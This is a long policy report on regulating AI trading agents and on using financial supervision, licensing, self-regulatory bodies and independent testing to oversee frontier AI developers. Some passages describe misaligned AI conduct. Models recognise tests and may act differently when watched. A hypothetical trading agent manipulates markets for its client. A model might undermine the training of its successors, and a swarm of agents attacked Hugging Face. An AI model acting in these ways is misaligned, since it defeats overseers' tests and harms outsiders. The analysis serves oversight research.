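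These duties bind investment firms, so they would not apply to a retail customer with a connected agent. The rules for people who trade directly on an exchange through a broker's systems don't normally cover ordinary online brokerage either. But the ban on market manipulation applies to everyone, and civil liability for it does not generally require intent. A customer could therefore be liable if their agent discovered that placing and cancelling large orders moves the price and used that tactic, even if the customer had never heard of it.

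### Suitability in the European Union

MiFID II, which has applied since 2018, requires a firm to assess whether an investment suits a client before recommending it or buying it for a portfolio the firm manages. The firm must have a reasonable basis for believing that the investment fits the client's objectives and risk tolerance, that the client can afford the possible losses, and that the client has the experience and knowledge to understand the risks. If the firm can't get the information it needs, it must not recommend or buy the investment.

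That test covers decisions to trade as well as recommendations, so it avoids the American argument over whether an agent that buys without asking has made a recommendation. Under Article 54 of the 2017 regulation that supplements MiFID II, a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". Britain kept the same rules after leaving the EU, in COBS 9A of the FCA's handbook.

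Another part of Article 54 would restrain agents that trade often. When a firm switches a client from one investment to another, it must be able to show that the benefits of the switch outweigh the costs. If an agent sold one technology fund to buy another each week, the firm would need more than the latest news to justify the switches. Regulators could question such trading without presuming that any particular level of turnover is excessive.

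The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued a statement on AI in retail investing in May 2024. It told firms that their management bodies remain responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use outside tools such as ChatGPT, with or without their managers' approval. In 2025, ESMA warned investors that publicly available AI tools are not authorised or supervised to give investment advice.

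The EU's protection is much weaker for customers who connect an agent themselves. A broker that only carries out orders does not assess suitability. For complex products, it must ask whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and warn them if not. It can skip these steps for ordinary listed shares and most mainstream funds. Under MiFID's suitability rules, when a human representative acts for a client, the firm assesses the representative's knowledge. The wording covers only natural persons, so an AI agent's knowledge of finance would not count.

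### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act matters less for trading agents than its reputation suggests, because its heaviest duties apply to uses it lists as high-risk, and choosing investments and placing trades are not on the list. Only two of the listed uses are specifically financial. One is assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

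Providers of high-risk systems will need risk management, good data, logs, human oversight and accuracy testing. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. Even then, they would not apply to an agent that only rebalances a portfolio. If the agent also decided whether a customer could borrow, that part of its work would be high-risk.

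Some of the Act's other provisions apply to trading agents. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An agent could break that ban by pressing confused elderly customers to take bigger risks, but not merely by choosing a bad fund.

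At the end of 2025, The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported uncertainty over how the Act would treat agents in finance, and described British banks as ahead of their European rivals in customer-facing trials. It attributed their lead partly to the FCA's testing schemes, in which firms can try products with the regulator's help. For investment agents, most of the relevant rules are in MiFID II, which is older than the Act and more demanding on this point.

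### Singapore's guidelines and runtime safeguards

Singapore has a single regulator for brokers, advisers, banks and insurers, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is also the central bank. MAS published draft guidelines on AI risk management on 13 November 2025, and the consultation closed on 31 January 2026. The guidelines set out what MAS expects of financial institutions and expressly cover AI agents, according to Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*.

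Under the draft MAS guidelines, a firm would list its AI systems and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The rating would determine how much testing, monitoring and human oversight the system needs. An agent that trades on its own would score high on reliance even if its model were simple. This approach is close to the one the American OCC gave its examiners a year later. MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, but MAS can take a firm's compliance into account when judging how risky the firm is. In March, MAS published a handbook on applying such controls, produced by a group of banks and other firms (Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026)).

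The more original document is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR, which MAS published with financial institutions and technology companies on 3 July 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains the reasoning: agents act faster than people can practically intervene, so firms need controls that work while the agent is running. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* describes the result as a set of governance checkpoints. They amount to four safeguards:

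1. **Authorisation.** The firm defines in advance what the agent may do. For a retired client, it might allow trades in diversified funds, cap shares at 30% of the portfolio and keep a year's spending in cash.
2. **A check before execution.** The firm's systems compare each proposed action with the mandate, the firm's policies and its risk limits. If the agent tries to put half the portfolio into one technology fund, the order should go no further.
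3. **Human oversight.** The framework also covers when a person must become involved, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. A firm could send someone any order that moves more than a tenth of a client's savings and let smaller ones through.
4. **Records.** For every decision, the firm keeps enough to review what happened, establish who was accountable and put things right if the result was not what anyone intended.

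The second safeguard protects customers better than the American market access rule does, because an affordable $50,000 order can still break a client's mandate.

SAFR's weakness is that it depends entirely on the mandate. If the firm sets the cap at 90% because the client ticked the wrong box, the check will approve a bad trade and the records will show no error. Some harm also builds up through trades that are each within the limits. The framework is for financial institutions, so it offers little to someone who connects an outside agent to a broker that hasn't adopted it.

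SAFR is also voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't indicate what MAS will require in future. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) calls it "industry-developed". That should make it practical, but it also gives the industry little reason to propose controls it would find expensive.

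### One bad trade under three systems

Suppose a retired woman has saved 80,000 in the local currency and withdraws 500 a month. An agent with authority to trade puts 60,000 of it into a fund that uses borrowed money to magnify gains and losses on technology shares. The fund falls 30% within six weeks, and she loses 18,000, or three years of withdrawals.

| | Britain | European Union | Singapore |
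|---|---|---|---|
| Before a firm's own agent trades | The firm must assess suitability | The firm must assess suitability | An adviser needs a reasonable basis for any recommendation; SAFR's checks are voluntary |
| After the trade | The firm must monitor customers' outcomes | The firm must report large falls | The draft guidelines call for monitoring of the AI system |
| If she connected the agent herself | The Consumer Duty covers the broker's own service | The broker checks her knowledge if the fund is complex | The broker checks her knowledge if the fund is complex |

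If the agent belongs to an investment firm in Britain or the EU, the firm should have recorded, before the trade, why this fund suited a retired woman who lives on her savings. It is hard to imagine a convincing record. An explanation that the model writes after she complains would not make up for a missing assessment. EU portfolio managers must also tell a client by the end of the day on which the portfolio falls 10%, and again at each further 10%. Her portfolio is down 22.5%, so she should have had two warnings.

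In Britain, a customer can take a complaint about an AI agent to the ombudsman without proving a breach in court. She can also sue the firm for breaking the suitability rules, but not for breaching the Consumer Duty. To punish the manager in charge of the agent, the Financial Conduct Authority must prove both that the firm broke the rules and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The customer's refund does not depend on the case against the manager.

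Her position in an EU court depends more on the country, because national law largely decides who must prove what in a claim for damages. The European Commission proposed an AI liability law that would have made it easier to show that an AI system caused a loss, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not losses from bad investments.

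In Singapore, a customer can claim damages from an adviser who recommended an investment without a reasonable basis, if she reasonably relied on the recommendation and lost money by doing so. This rule fits an agent that proposes a fund and waits for her approval. If the agent buys without asking, the firm may argue, as an American broker would, that it made no recommendation, and she may have to rely on her contract and the rules for fund managers. But if the firm had adopted SAFR and given the agent a sensible mandate, the order would have failed the check and she would not have lost the money.

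In all three jurisdictions, the customer's position is worst if she connected the agent herself. A European or Singaporean broker that gave the right warning about a complex fund has done most of what these rules require, even if only the agent read the warning. A British broker would also have to explain why it let a customer like her hand most of her savings to an outside agent, and what it did when the losses began. The ombudsman could hear her complaint against the broker, but probably not one against the AI company whose model chose the fund.

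## How well supervision has controlled human advisers and financial models

The rules covered so far, from FINRA's to Singapore's, depend on someone noticing a problem and then stopping it, and supervisors can fail at either step. If a firm notices 60% of serious problems and stops half of those in time, it stops 30% overall. Noticing 90% would raise this to 45%, but stopping 90% of the problems it already notices would raise it to 54%. Which improvement is worth more depends on the step at which controls have tended to fail.

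### How common misconduct is among human advisers

The best evidence on human advisers comes from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of brokers' careers and disciplinary histories. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used it to follow about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. The paper counted six of FINRA's 23 categories of entries as misconduct, including criminal cases, regulators' penalties and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. It left out bankruptcies and complaints that were pending, denied or withdrawn.

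By this measure, 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record, and 0.60% received a new entry in any one year. The median settlement with a customer was $40,000.

Misconduct was also heavily concentrated. Advisers with a first entry stayed in the data for another 3.6 years on average, so if misconduct struck at random, the share who offended again would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)³·⁶ ≈ 2%

The actual share among currently registered advisers was 27%. An adviser with a record was 2.4 percentage points more likely to receive a new entry than colleagues at the same firm in the same county and year, which makes past offenders about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

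Employers did act on misconduct, and about half of advisers with new misconduct had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. So out of every 100 offenders, roughly 50 kept their jobs and 22 soon had new ones. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) adds that honest advisers tend to leave for stricter firms after a colleague's misconduct, so tolerant firms lose some of the people most likely to object to further misconduct.

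Most of this is a failure to act, since all these cases were already in a public database. Customers could have avoided many repeat offenders by looking them up. Egan and colleagues suspect that many customers don't know the records exist. They found more misconduct at firms with retail customers and in counties with older and less educated populations. Since 2020 firms have had to disclose disciplinary history in a short form for customers, but within months the SEC warned them not to leave it out, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC warns firms not to omit disciplinary history from Form CRS* (2020).

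Some of the repeat entries may arise because firms settle weak complaints to save legal costs, or because advisers with a record attract closer scrutiny. A single episode can also produce entries in two different years. But the results were similar when Egan and colleagues counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading.

The study has no comparison group of unsupervised advisers, so it can't show how much misconduct supervision prevented. It also counts only reported misconduct. That makes 0.60% a poor benchmark for AI agents, because a firm that logs every trade will find errors that a human broker's customers would never have noticed.

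### Whether stricter duties reduced misconduct

American states differ on whether brokers owe customers a fiduciary duty, and 14 imposed none. Yuan (2025), in *From Conflict to Trust*, compared counties on either side of state borders, where incomes, ages and education were similar but the law differed. Between 2005 and 2015, the share of brokers with new misconduct each year was 0.158 percentage points lower where a duty applied, a reduction of roughly 30% relative to the average of 0.49%.

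Because states with stricter laws might still attract different brokers, Yuan also looked at what happened after April 2016, when the Department of Labor extended fiduciary duty to brokers who advise on retirement accounts. This was a bigger change in states that had imposed no duty before. From 2013 to 2020, the share of brokers with new misconduct fell by about 20% more in those states' border counties, and the number of incidents per broker fell by about 40% more.

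Yuan estimates the saving at about $300,000 per county per year, which is 250 brokers multiplied by 0.003 fewer incidents per broker and an average loss of $400,000 per incident. A few very large cases raise that average.

A court struck the rule down in 2018, so the study mostly measures how firms reacted to a duty they expected. Such a reaction is plausible because Deloitte reported that firms had prepared quickly for the rule. Misconduct also fell sharply after 2016 in the states that already had a duty, so something else was also reducing misconduct.

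In the same data, people registered only as investment advisers, who have always owed a fiduciary duty, had a higher rate of recorded misconduct than brokers. They also had more experience and may serve different clients, so the border comparison is the fairer test of whether the duty works. But the higher rate is a good reason not to treat the legal standard as sufficient, and Egan and colleagues found the same pattern of repeat offending among advisers who were already fiduciaries.

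The quality of advice may have improved too. Brokers had tended to recommend funds that paid them more, and those funds went on to earn lower returns. Morningstar (2021) found that after the Department of Labor published its draft rule, the payments still attracted money to these funds but no longer predicted worse returns.

Reg BI is harder to judge because it took effect nationwide all at once, during the pandemic. Examiners later found that some brokers lacked adequate written policies for identifying conflicts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC staff finds B-Ds lack policies needed to comply with Reg BI* (2023). The Institute for the Fiduciary Standard, which campaigns for a stricter standard, told a court in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2023) that the rule had not improved advice. Missing policies are evidence of poor compliance, but they don't show whether customers ended up with better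 or worse investments.

### Banks that examiners watch more closely

Examiners spend the most time on large and troubled banks, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful even if it helped.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using arbitrary differences between Federal Reserve districts. Twelve regional Reserve Banks supervise the banking companies in their own districts, and the district boundaries date from 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A bank with $20 billion would be one of the most important in St Louis but a minor one in New York.

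The researchers first checked that high-ranking banks get more attention from examiners. Examiners' time records for 2006 to 2014 showed that the top banks in a district, roughly the largest five, received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. They then matched top banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared how the two groups did.

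Bad loans made up a 15–25% smaller share of lending at the more closely supervised banks, and the gap in risk widened in downturns. Their earnings were also steadier. The researchers estimate that 20% more supervisory hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which made a bank safer by about as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. Profits were no lower, and growth was not significantly slower.

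This is the strongest evidence in favour of supervision because it separates the effect of supervisors' attention from the effect of a bank's size. The main doubt is whether being large relative to other banks in its area makes a bank safer for other reasons, such as weaker competition or more loyal depositors. Hirtle and colleagues found that their results held when they controlled for each bank's share of local deposits and tried several other measures, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. All three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is itself a supervisor.

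The study also can't show what the examiners did with their extra hours. It compares more supervision with less, rather than with none, and it leaves out the very largest banks because there are no comparable banks to match them with. The bigger limitation for retail customers is that it measures whether banks were sound, and a bank can have steady earnings partly because it treats its customers badly.

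### JPMorgan's London Whale

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office took very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Rivals called one of the traders the London Whale. The bank lost about $6.2 billion. SR 11-7, which calls for independent validation of models, had been in force since April 2011.

The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss it expected to exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 it was over its VaR limit. At the end of that month it switched to a new model, which brought it back within the limit even though it had sold nothing. The new model cut the measured risk by 50% overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the later Senate investigation.

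Part of the new calculation ran on spreadsheets, and one of them contained a simple mistake. To measure how much a rate had moved, it should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates:

(new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

It divided by their sum instead:

(new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated the change as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The error halved every movement it affected, so the portfolio looked less volatile than it was. JPMorgan's investigators could not establish exactly how much this lowered the total risk estimate.

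The mistake got through, but several other controls could have limited the loss:

| Control | What went wrong | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model review | Reviewers missed the formula. They noted that the spreadsheets were "error prone", but the bank approved the model and never automated it | Both |
| Risk limits | The office broke other limits as well, one group of them by a wide margin, and its head agreed to raise the limit | Acting |
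| A second risk measure | It put possible losses at $6.3 billion, and a risk manager called the figure "garbage" | Acting |
| Risk committee and managers | The committee rarely met, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders | Both |
| Price checks | Staff accepted values that flattered the traders' positions, which hid part of the loss | Detecting |
| The OCC | Examiners did not follow up reports of broken limits, or notice when the office's regular reports stopped arriving | Both |

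The details on model review and the committee come from JPMorgan's own investigation, as reported by CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The bank had reached a similar view by July 2012. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), it called the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor and admitted that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio.

A better validator might have caught the error in the formula. But even with the error, the bank had breached its limits and had an accurate warning of the eventual loss, and the people with authority to cut the positions explained away both. A quantitative control is of little use if the manager it constrains can change the limit or the model.

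JPMorgan didn't follow SR 11-7, because its reviewers offered little of the effective challenge the guidance called for. The case is therefore stronger evidence against supervision than against the text of the guidance, since the OCC's examiners were responsible for noticing that a very large bank was ignoring it. But a single case can't show how often validation fails, especially when people study it because it went wrong and nobody publishes a list of the bad models that reviewers stopped.

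JPMorgan absorbed the loss and still reported a record profit of $21.3 billion for 2012. Capital rules protect a bank and its depositors even when every control on a model fails, but a customer with $1,700 in an agent's account has no similar protection.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, mostly on deposits from technology companies and their investors. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

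The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work that April. Its *Key Takeaways* separate the problems examiners failed to appreciate from those they saw but did not get fixed. Examiners underestimated the danger of so many large, uninsured deposits from one industry. They rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and its liquidity (ability to meet withdrawals) strong.

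Examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. They reported serious problems with liquidity planning in November 2021. They also considered downgrading the bank's governance rating that autumn, but because a previous team had rated it satisfactory only months earlier, they waited until August 2022. The downgrade should normally have led to an enforcement agreement, but officials were still passing a draft between them when the bank failed almost seven months later.

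By then Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings, three times the average for similar banks, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*.

The Federal Reserve blamed part of the delay on a change of policy after 2018. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve also had 3% fewer supervisory staff in 2022 than in 2016, while the industry's assets had grown by 37%.

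Critics think this is too lenient on the examiners. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness called it the wrong diagnosis and argued that supervisors had focused on processes instead of the risks that mattered. The list of open findings partly supports this. Of the 31 findings, 13 concerned information technology, data or security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rates. On this view, the number of findings is evidence of poor detection, because a long list can obscure the two or three items that could destroy a bank.

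The policy change can't fully explain the delay either, because the problem was known years earlier. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, points out that the review cites an inspector general's 2011 finding that examiners had identified banks' risks but not acted in time. Earlier action might not have saved the bank, but it would have given managers more time to raise capital or sell bonds before depositors panicked.

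A single failure is weak evidence of how examiners usually perform. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. Stricter supervisors made troubled banks recognize losses sooner and closed the banks faster, which reduced the cost to the deposit insurer. These findings fit the typical failure, in which bad loans reduce a bank's capital slowly enough for examiners to measure the losses, but they are less reassuring about a collapse that takes two days.

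Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision can also reduce lending, and examiners who act sooner, on less evidence, will sometimes restrict a bank that would have been fine. How much evidence to require is a policy choice. In SR 26-2, the agencies chose to require more evidence before examiners criticise how a bank manages its models. Federal Reserve staff said this kind of requirement had slowed them down at Silicon Valley Bank.

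## Financial supervision as a model for overseeing goal-directed AI

Financial supervision has become a popular model for overseeing AI developers, even though bank examiners have often found problems but failed to get them fixed, as at Silicon Valley Bank. Supporters of the model would apply it beyond trading agents to goal-directed AI in general, meaning AI that chooses its own actions to bring about an outcome, whether it is managing a portfolio, running experiments or breaking into a computer network.

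Financial supervision is an appealing model partly because the American government has been improvising its oversight of AI. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

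### Continuing supervision of AI developers

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, wants officials to oversee the companies that build the most capable models much as examiners oversee banks. He defines supervision as the power to get private information without opening an investigation, combined with discretion over how to respond to it. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level, evaluate products before launch and ask for changes.

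Under Wills's plan, a law would forbid some activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices among companies. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

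Wills argues for supervision because many of the worst AI risks are still speculative. Detailed rules written now would probably address the wrong things, but if the government waits, it will have no expertise when it needs it. He accepts that supervisors might act arbitrarily, become too deferential to the companies or drift into unrelated subjects. His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore limits supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation would work, supervision could work, and the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion.

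In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Bennett argues that frequent information and staff who know one company well matter more to supervision than having inspectors on site, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The OCC tends to station staff at banks, while British regulators mostly don't. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so supervising them with teams of that size would take 45 to 120 people. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so the largest staff would cost about $120 million a year in salaries. Few government agencies could pay that, but the companies could easily afford it through fees.

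Bennett's best argument for continuous supervision is that developers concentrate their safety tests around a new model's release but may use the model for their own research long before then. The model could undermine the training of its successors, or someone could steal it, before those tests take place.

Leicht would send in outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, because he thinks the government lacks the talent. They would join the company's internal chat, read its logs and question executives, but their only power would be to report directly to officials. He suggests starting with a phone call from the White House, and concedes that governing this way is "not precisely constitutional". His plan could begin quickly, but it would stop working as soon as an administration lost interest.

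These plans all involve watching a company rather than approving a product. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for this approach at greater length, noting that American law often regulates the firm itself where products change quickly, as in insurance and finance.

### A FINRA for AI

Google proposed a self-regulatory body for AI in June 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Under the Hassabis plan, the industry would pay for a standards body overseen by the federal government. Independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological threats (Claims Journal, 2026). The administration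 drafted an executive order to create such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort has stalled.

Thomas has worked out the most detailed design. Membership would be compulsory for any American company with a model trained using 10²⁶ or more operations. He admits that this threshold measures the size of the training run and is a poor measure of what a model can do, so he wants the supervising agency to eventually replace it with a test of capability. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, roughly as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Staff would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models that a company keeps for its own use would also have to pass safety tests. A levy on computing providers would fund the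 body, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its money.

He would put the body under an enlarged Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests models. The SEC has more experience supervising such bodies but can't evaluate a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. To stop the industry from writing weak rules and never improving them, the supervising agency could ask for a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's proposal was inadequate.

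An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expresses doubt that the arrangement would stay private. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, described the government's role in self-regulation as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress gave the SEC far more control over the industry bodies' rules and penalties. The courts have also favored more government oversight. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

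A private body that can block a model's release holds a power that normally belongs to the government, so courts will want close public control of it. That control brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Cato would therefore leave research, testing and auditing to several specialised private bodies and keep sanctions with federal agencies. Thomas's design already allows appeals to an agency and then to a court, which partly answers the objection to private power but doesn't remove the delays.

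A single company could also dominate an AI body more easily than it could FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have only six, each rich enough to hire away its staff. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) acknowledges that the model is awkward but still supports it, because ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow for AI.

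### Licences

A licence works in finance because a broker can do very little without one. Exchanges, clearing firms and other brokers won't deal with a firm that has lost its registration. A developer that sells access to a hosted model similarly depends on others, since it needs enormous data centres and often reaches its customers through cloud companies. Thomas would use this dependence to control foreign models, by forbidding American cloud hosts to offer any model the new body had not certified.

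Open-weight models are much harder to license because anyone can download the files and run them. If an agency revoked the developer's licence, existing copies would still work. Thomas proposes a public register of approved open models and would require each company that deploys one to attest that it has not weakened the safeguards. He reasonably expects this to reach businesses better than individuals. The individuals it misses would include people planning attacks, who won't consult the register.

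A financial licence also mostly covers dealings with the public. A start-up that tests trading software on its own computers with pretend money can't hurt anyone, so regulators can wait until it looks for customers. An AI developer could cause serious harm before it had any customers, so its licence would have to cover training and internal use. Wills and Thomas both recognise this, so their proposals are more intrusive than the financial rules they are based on.

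### A duty to a named client

Advisers' fiduciary duty works because it is owed to a specific client. The adviser knows who the client is, what the client needs and how much money is at stake, and the client can complain.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin tried to extend this idea to technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that online companies that collect personal data resemble doctors and lawyers, because people depend on them, tell them sensitive facts and can't check how they use those facts. He concluded that such companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The argument transfers easily to AI assistants, because people tell them far more than they ever typed into a search engine.

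Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a doctor doesn't normally earn more by acting against patients, but a social network that sells advertising earns more when its users stay longer and reveal more. The company's directors also owe duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen therefore argued that a real duty of loyalty to users would require the company to give up much of its business. A weaker duty would change little, and might distract legislators from competition law and from limits on the business model.

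Their critique is weaker against an AI company that earns its money from subscriptions, though Lange's point about training models for engagement restores some of its force. Investment advisers have shareholders too, and they still owe clients a duty of loyalty. But advisers do one fairly narrow job, under a regulator that inspects them. A general assistant might handle someone's savings, divorce and medical symptoms in the same afternoon, and it is much less clear what loyalty requires across all three.

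A duty to the client also doesn't protect anyone else. Suppose a trading agent can earn its client $5,000 by placing and cancelling orders that mislead a thousand other traders, who lose $10 each. An agent that considered only its client's interest would do this, even though the other traders would lose twice as much as the client gained.

Finance has a separate ban on market manipulation for such cases, and a fiduciary may not break the law for a client anyway. Outside finance, the general law of crime and negligence has to cover them, and many of the harms that worry AI researchers fall on strangers. Leicht recounts that a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face was not the client, so greater loyalty to the client would not have protected it. Designers who borrow fiduciary duty would have to add duties to outsiders, which nobody has written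 in much detail.

### Independent testing

Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) proposes that AI companies adopt a structure common in banks. The people who build and release models form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which advises and challenges the first. Internal auditors, the third line, check both and report to the board rather than to management. The structure would show who is responsible for each risk and make gaps easier to find. But it can't make people act independently, and some of JPMorgan's risk managers didn't do so during the London Whale trades.

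Bennett points out that finance can measure value at risk and nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, but nobody agrees on how to measure the safety of an AI model. He thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. The lack of an agreed measure also weakens supervision, because an examiner who wants to stop a release will have no accepted figure to cite, while the company will have many of its own.

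A more basic problem is that validation assumes a system behaves the same way in use as it did under test. This is a reasonable assumption for a credit-scoring formula, which can't tell whether it is being tested. But the system cards that AI developers published in 2026 (the safety reports that accompany new models) describe models that show signs of recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so the results aren't necessarily wrong. However, a clean test record is informative only if the model behaves the same way in use, and that can no longer be assumed.

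The effect on the 95% upper bound for the failure rate, which is about 3 ÷ n after n clean tests, is easy to work out. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well on those. Only the others carry any information about how it behaves in use, so the bound becomes

3 ÷ ((1 − r) × n)

If a model recognises 90% of 3,000 clean tests as tests, the upper bound on its rate of misconduct in use rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises them all, the record is no evidence of how it behaves in use. The tester usually doesn't know what share the model recognises. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so counting the mentions underestimates that share.

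Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel engines, which contained software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, whereas a model might learn to treat tests differently without anyone at the company wanting it to, but the remedy is much the same, which is to measure behaviour in use. For a trading agent, that means sampling real orders after release, replaying real customer instructions, and limiting how much it can trade until its record in use is long enough. This works well for frequent, minor mistakes, but poorly for failures that would be unacceptable even once.

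Updates also make test results outdated. Han argues that a firm should have to reauthorise an agent whenever the model, the arrangement of its parts or the retained evidence changes materially. He found that keeping the same model version is not enough, because that doesn't preserve everything else the supplier runs around the model.

### Confidential examination

Banks tell examiners information they would never publish, because examiners must keep it confidential and return often. A bank that hides a problem can expect a longer and more expensive inspection. Examiners also see many banks, so they know what a normal one looks like.

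The incentive to be frank would probably work at AI developers too. Bennett suggests that supervisors look at models' written reasoning, logs of their output and "helpful-only" models, which are versions that developers use in testing and that lack the usual refusals. Secrecy would matter even more than in banking, since a leak could expose security weaknesses or the model itself. He would have supervisors do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices, without taking away a copy of the model.

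The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. If a bank's AI agent runs on a rented model, regulators could arguably examine that part of the supplier's work, though the Act would not cover the supplier's research.

Expertise is harder to supply. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the expertise gap between regulators and companies is even wider in AI than in finance and likely to grow, because financial regulators at least understand the kinds of risk their industry faces. Wills replies that government can offer experts decision-making power and public service instead of the highest salaries. Thomas doubts that Congress will ever let civil servants earn $1 million, which is one of his main reasons for preferring a private body. Leicht would use evaluators who already have the expertise.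 Any of these approaches could find enough good people to oversee six companies, but people who used to work with a company's staff, or may later join it, are not ideal for restraining it.

Bennett repeats Wills's list of protections against this. Supervisors would switch to supervising a different company at least every five years and wait several years before taking a job with one they had supervised. Teams would examine the same question at several companies at once, and a second agency would check their work. But in AI, with six companies and a small pool of experts, rotation would waste knowledge that took years to build, and a long waiting period would discourage applicants.

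Bennett also explains that supervisors normally assess a company's process for managing risk and leave the risk itself to the company. Critics blamed this habit for supervisors' failure to act on Silicon Valley Bank's interest rate risk. An AI developer could similarly have a well-staffed safety committee and complete records but still have a dangerous model. Supervisors would need to repeat some of the developer's tests themselves, at least the ones with surprising results.

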